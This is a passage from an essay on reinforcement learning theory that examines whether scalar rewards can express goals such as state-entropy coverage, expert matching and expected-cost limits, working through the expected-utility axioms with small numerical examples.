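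Zahavy, Singh and colleagues claim that any algorithm that solves standard reinforcement learning problems can serve as a subroutine for maximising a concave utility. Their abstract also states that stationary rewards cannot express such goals. The two statements are compatible because the reward in their method changes from round to round.

The reward-is-enough hypothesis could be true even if no reward expresses state entropy. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns 1 for every round pebble it collects. Such an agent might learn to search a beach evenly, without being rewarded for doing so, because it finds more pebbles that way. Conversely, a method for turning F into a series of rewards gives no evidence about how intelligence arises. Abel and colleagues, who proved that some tasks have no Markov reward, leave the reward-is-enough hypothesis for future work. The dispute over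 changing rewards therefore mainly concerns Sutton's hypothesis.

### The reply from multi-objective learning

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) dispute Silver and colleagues' description of scalar reward as the general case and multi-objective learning as a specialised one. They argue that scalar reward is the special case, since a scalar is a vector with one component. Animals and machines usually have several conflicting objectives, and adding them up with fixed weights limits the trade-offs an agent can find. No choice of weights makes a trade-off optimal if it lies in a concave region, or dent, of the Pareto front, which is the set of outcomes where improving one objective means worsening another.

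This argument needs a qualification when policies can be stochastic. In the two-branch example, left gives 0.9 to one party and right gives 0.9 to the other. If a third branch gives each party 0.3, a deterministic agent that wants to maximise the smaller return should take it, yet no weighted sum favours it. But if the agent can toss a coin between left and right, each party's expected return is 0.45, and the third branch is no longer worth taking. With stochastic policies, the achievable expected returns always form a convex set, so every point on the Pareto front maximises some weighted sum. The difficulty from the original two-branch example remains, because a weighted sum permits the even split but can't single it out.

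Vamplew and colleagues recommend a vector of rewards with a possibly nonlinear utility. This formulation includes convex reinforcement learning in finite environments if each state-action pair has its own reward component.

Their evidence from biology is less decisive. They point out that food is worth more to a hungry animal, and that pain demands a quicker response than hunger. But *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes that a fixed function can merge several drives into one number, and that context-dependent weights can become part of the state. The paper also gives a harder case, a goal that sets limits on expected quantities.

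Vamplew and colleagues also argue that maximising a single reward without limit is dangerous, and that separate objectives make an agent's decisions easier to explain and correct. These are reasons to keep objectives separate even when a single reward could express their combination.

### What the changing reward contributes

A defender of Sutton's hypothesis can point out that his wording does not require a fixed reward. In the expert-matching game, the agent is never given F or the expert's occupancy measure. It receives a single number for each visit, which is all an ordinary algorithm needs to improve its policy, and the average of its policies approaches the expert's behaviour.

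Bowling and colleagues' definition of "objective goals" in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* similarly lets a designer compute the reward from observations that the agent lacks. The designer could therefore record earlier runs and use them to adjust the reward.

However, F defines the goal, not the agent's rewards. The designer writes down F, and the reward player computes each reward from F and the agent's past behaviour. No reward in the sequence makes p = 0.7 the only optimal policy, because each one either favours one side or makes every policy optimal. The agent's successive policies are "always left" and "always right", and only their average matches the expert.

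Counting such a sequence as an expression of the goal would also make Sutton's hypothesis nearly empty. Every differentiable F, concave or not, has a shadow reward that a learner can follow, so the hypothesis would exclude almost no smooth goal. The changing reward is better evidence for Zahavy and colleagues' claim that ordinary algorithms are useful for nonlinear goals than for a claim about what a goal is.

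### Can past behaviour become part of the state?

If the state included the agent's past behaviour, the changing reward would be a fixed function of that larger state. For some goals, the state only needs to record the current run. Abel and Ho mention methods that add a running total to the state for goals such as keeping a return within a given range. For state entropy in the two-branch example, the record has to cover earlier runs.

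In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give an example of a goal with constraints where no weighted sum of the rewards produces the desired policy. They instead add the Lagrange multipliers to the state and keep updating them while the policy runs. They prove that the agent's actions are then samples from an optimal policy.

The earlier safety example shows how this can work across runs. Each visit to the left side gives a reward of 1 − μ, so the agent goes left when μ is below 1 and right when it is above. A left run has a safety cost of 0.9, which is 0.3 over the limit of 0.6, and a right run is 0.6 under the limit. With a step size of 0.1, μ rises by 0.03 after a left run and falls by 0.06 after a right run. If μ starts at 0.96, the agent goes left, then left again at 0.99, then right at 1.02, which returns μ to 0.96. The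 agent therefore goes left in two runs out of three, the best share the limit allows. One policy does this without a stored mixture, but the rule that updates μ uses the limit.

Even with the record in the state, an agent that maximises its total reward may not reach the goal. In the example of the expert who goes left 70% of the time, suppose the state includes the share of earlier runs that went left. An agent that holds this share at 0.7 matches the expert and earns zero on every run. An agent that holds it at 0.6 earns 0.18 per visit on the left and −0.18 on the right. Because it goes left more often than right, its average reward is positive, so it earns more than the agent that matches the expert. The game avoids this problem because the agent ignores its own influence on later rewards.

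A designer can repair the reward by making it zero until, say, ten runs are complete, and then setting it to F of the pooled visits. An agent that remembers earlier runs will go left in exactly seven of the ten. This is a legitimate reward on a larger state, but it expresses the K-trial objective with K = 10. The agent may go left in the first seven runs and right in the last three, so no run has to be random. The reward therefore doesn't express the goal of going left with probability 0.7 in each run.

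### Five axioms

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* shows exactly where state entropy departs from expected reward. In the paper, a goal is a preference between probability distributions over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. A reward expresses the goal if it ranks all policies the same way the preference does. Below, A, B and C are distributions over histories, and pA + (1 − p)C means drawing a history from A with probability p and from C otherwise.

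| Axiom | Requirement | State entropy of expected visits | Average state entropy of single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two distributions, one is better or they are equally good | Yes | Yes |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Yes | Yes |
| Independence | A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, for 0 < p < 1 | No | Yes |
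| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Yes | Yes |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same step t before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by γ(t) | Yes, with discounted visits | No |

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. A preference satisfies them if and only if each history h has a utility u(h) and the preference ranks distributions by average utility. A reward that can depend on the whole history then follows immediately. For a new step t after history h, it is

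r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

These rewards add up to the utility of the complete history, apart from a constant. With the fifth axiom, the reward can be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the latest observation and action, though the discount may vary between steps.

State entropy fails independence in the two-branch example. "Always left" and "always right" both score 0.325, so independence requires that mixing each of them equally with "always right" gives equally good results. But one mixture is an even split, which scores 0.949, and the other is still "always right", which scores 0.325. No assignment of utilities to histories can reproduce this preference, because the average of two equal utilities is the same utility.

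State entropy satisfies the axioms other than independence, so the disagreement about this goal is entirely about independence. State entropy assigns a number to every distribution, and that number changes continuously as the mixture changes. The temporal axiom holds for discounted visits because the two mixtures it compares, written out in full, have the same expected visits.

The same conflict arises for any strictly concave F if two different occupancy measures have the same score. For example, if an expert goes left 70% of the time, the policies p = 0.4 and p = 1 both score −0.146, while their even mixture scores 0.

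Limits on expected costs also violate independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with a constrained problem. In the safety example, "always right" is better than "always left", which exceeds the limit. Mixing each equally with "always right" reverses the order, because going left half the time is within the limit and earns 0.45. Continuity also fails. "Always right" is worse than the best permitted policy, p = 2/3, and better than "always left". But adding any amount of "always left" to the best permitted policy exceeds the limit, so no mixture of the two is exactly as good as "always right". According to Shakerinava and colleagues, continuity is the axiom that makes a single number sufficient. Lexicographic goals, which Vamplew and colleagues also cite against scalar reward, violate it.

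Completeness is also a substantive assumption. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward cannot represent values that are incomparable or have no common measure.

### Single runs need memory, not a new kind of objective

The single-trial objective satisfies independence because it is already an average of scores for whole runs. A history-dependent reward is therefore enough.

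In the earlier example with the steps hall, room, hall, room, let u be the entropy of the visits so far. Entering the first room adds 0.693 to u, and returning to the hall subtracts 0.057. Entering the other room then adds 0.403, while entering the same room again adds only 0.057. The totals are 1.040 and 0.693, the entropies of the two complete runs. The reward for entering a given room depends on which room came before, so it isn't Markov. The temporal axiom fails for the same reason, since two runs that each visit the hall and one room are equally good on their own but not after an earlier visit to one of those rooms.

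Mutti and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two objectives. The expected-occupancy objective can express more rankings of policies than the single-trial objective, but fewer rankings of individual runs.

Needing memory and violating independence are different problems, and a larger state solves only the first. Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that maximises its average return minus a penalty on the variance. It first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. With a large enough penalty, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the problem to the temporal axiom and say that a larger state solves it. A larger state does allow a reward for the best policy here, but it can't reproduce the full ranking, which is their own standard, because this goal also violates independence. With a penalty weight of 1, a certain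 return of 0 and a coin toss between 0 and 2 both score 0. Independence requires an even mixture of the two to rank equally with them, but it scores −0.25.

### Is it reasonable to prefer a mixture?

Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that independence once made many people sceptical of expected utility theory. They defend independence by arguing that someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. The chocolate is the same in both cases and never arrives together with the fruit.

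This reasoning is persuasive for a robot that will make only one trip. Whichever way the coin lands, the robot explores one side and leaves the other unseen, so better coverage can't be a reason to prefer the toss.

The reasoning is much weaker if the robot makes many trips and pools the data. Both outcomes in the mixture then occur, so it is no longer a gamble between them. A thousand trips split evenly between left and right produce a map of both sides, which a thousand trips to the left can't do. Independence still holds if each "history" is the complete set of trips, but not if it is a single trip.

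Fairness can justify a coin toss even when the agent acts only once. If a clinic has one dose and two patients with equal need, drawing lots seems better than choosing one of them. A defender of the independence axiom can reply that the outcome should include how the clinic chose, so that "treated after a fair draw" and "treated by favouritism" have different utilities. This preserves expected utility, but the reward must then depend on the draw as well as on who receives the dose.

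An opponent provides another reason to randomise. A burglar can easily avoid a guard who always checks the same door. The guard's objective can still be an ordinary expected payoff, the probability of catching the burglar. Randomising helps because the burglar responds to the guard's policy, so the environment no longer has fixed transition probabilities.

An agent's preferences can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose an agent tosses a coin, gets "left", and then evaluates only its future. Going left has an entropy of 0.325 and a fresh toss has 0.949, so the agent prefers to toss again, and will after every toss. It can avoid this by evaluating its original plan as a whole, including the branch that the coin ruled out. There is a reason to count that branch when the objective concerns pooled data or fairness, but it is hard to find one for a single robot on one mapping trip.

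### Writing a fixed reward for coverage or matching

Suppose a designer wants an even split in the two-branch example and rewards both sides equally. Every policy is then optimal, so what the agent does depends on its initial policy, random errors and how it breaks ties. If the reward is even slightly higher on one side, an untrained agent that chooses at random may look balanced, and training can destroy that balance while increasing the return.

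Learning the reward from people doesn't avoid the problem. If they compare one left run with one right run, they should rate the two equally, and a reward that fits this answer is the same for both sides. Such comparisons never show that people prefer an even split across the whole set of runs. Skalse and Abate warn more generally that most reward-learning algorithms fit a scalar Markov reward, which is the wrong model for many goals. Subramani and colleagues call for methods that can learn other kinds of objective, although they found no kind of objective that is both highly expressive and easy to optimise.

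The designer therefore has to decide whether each run should visit the rooms evenly, or only the collection of runs. If each run must cover everything and can do so, a reward with memory is appropriate, like the one that gives 0.403 for a new room and 0.057 for a repeated one. If only the collection matters, the designer should keep F in the training loop, recompute the reward as behaviour changes, and deploy the mixture of policies unless the method guarantees that the last policy is good.

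A fixed reward can still work if the designer already knows the right proportions and can add a random signal to the state. To match the 70% expert, the environment could show the agent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and give a reward of 1 for going left on heads or right on tails. The only optimal policy is then to follow the coin, which produces the expert's visits. But this reward doesn't measure how well the agent matches the expert. An agent that ignores the coin and goes left 70% of the time produces the same visits and gets an average reward of only 0.58. In a larger environment, finding the right proportions would mean solving the original problem first.

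In all these cases, the designer should test the agent using F instead of the return. This means measuring the agent's visits and computing F from them, or averaging F over single runs if each run has to be good.
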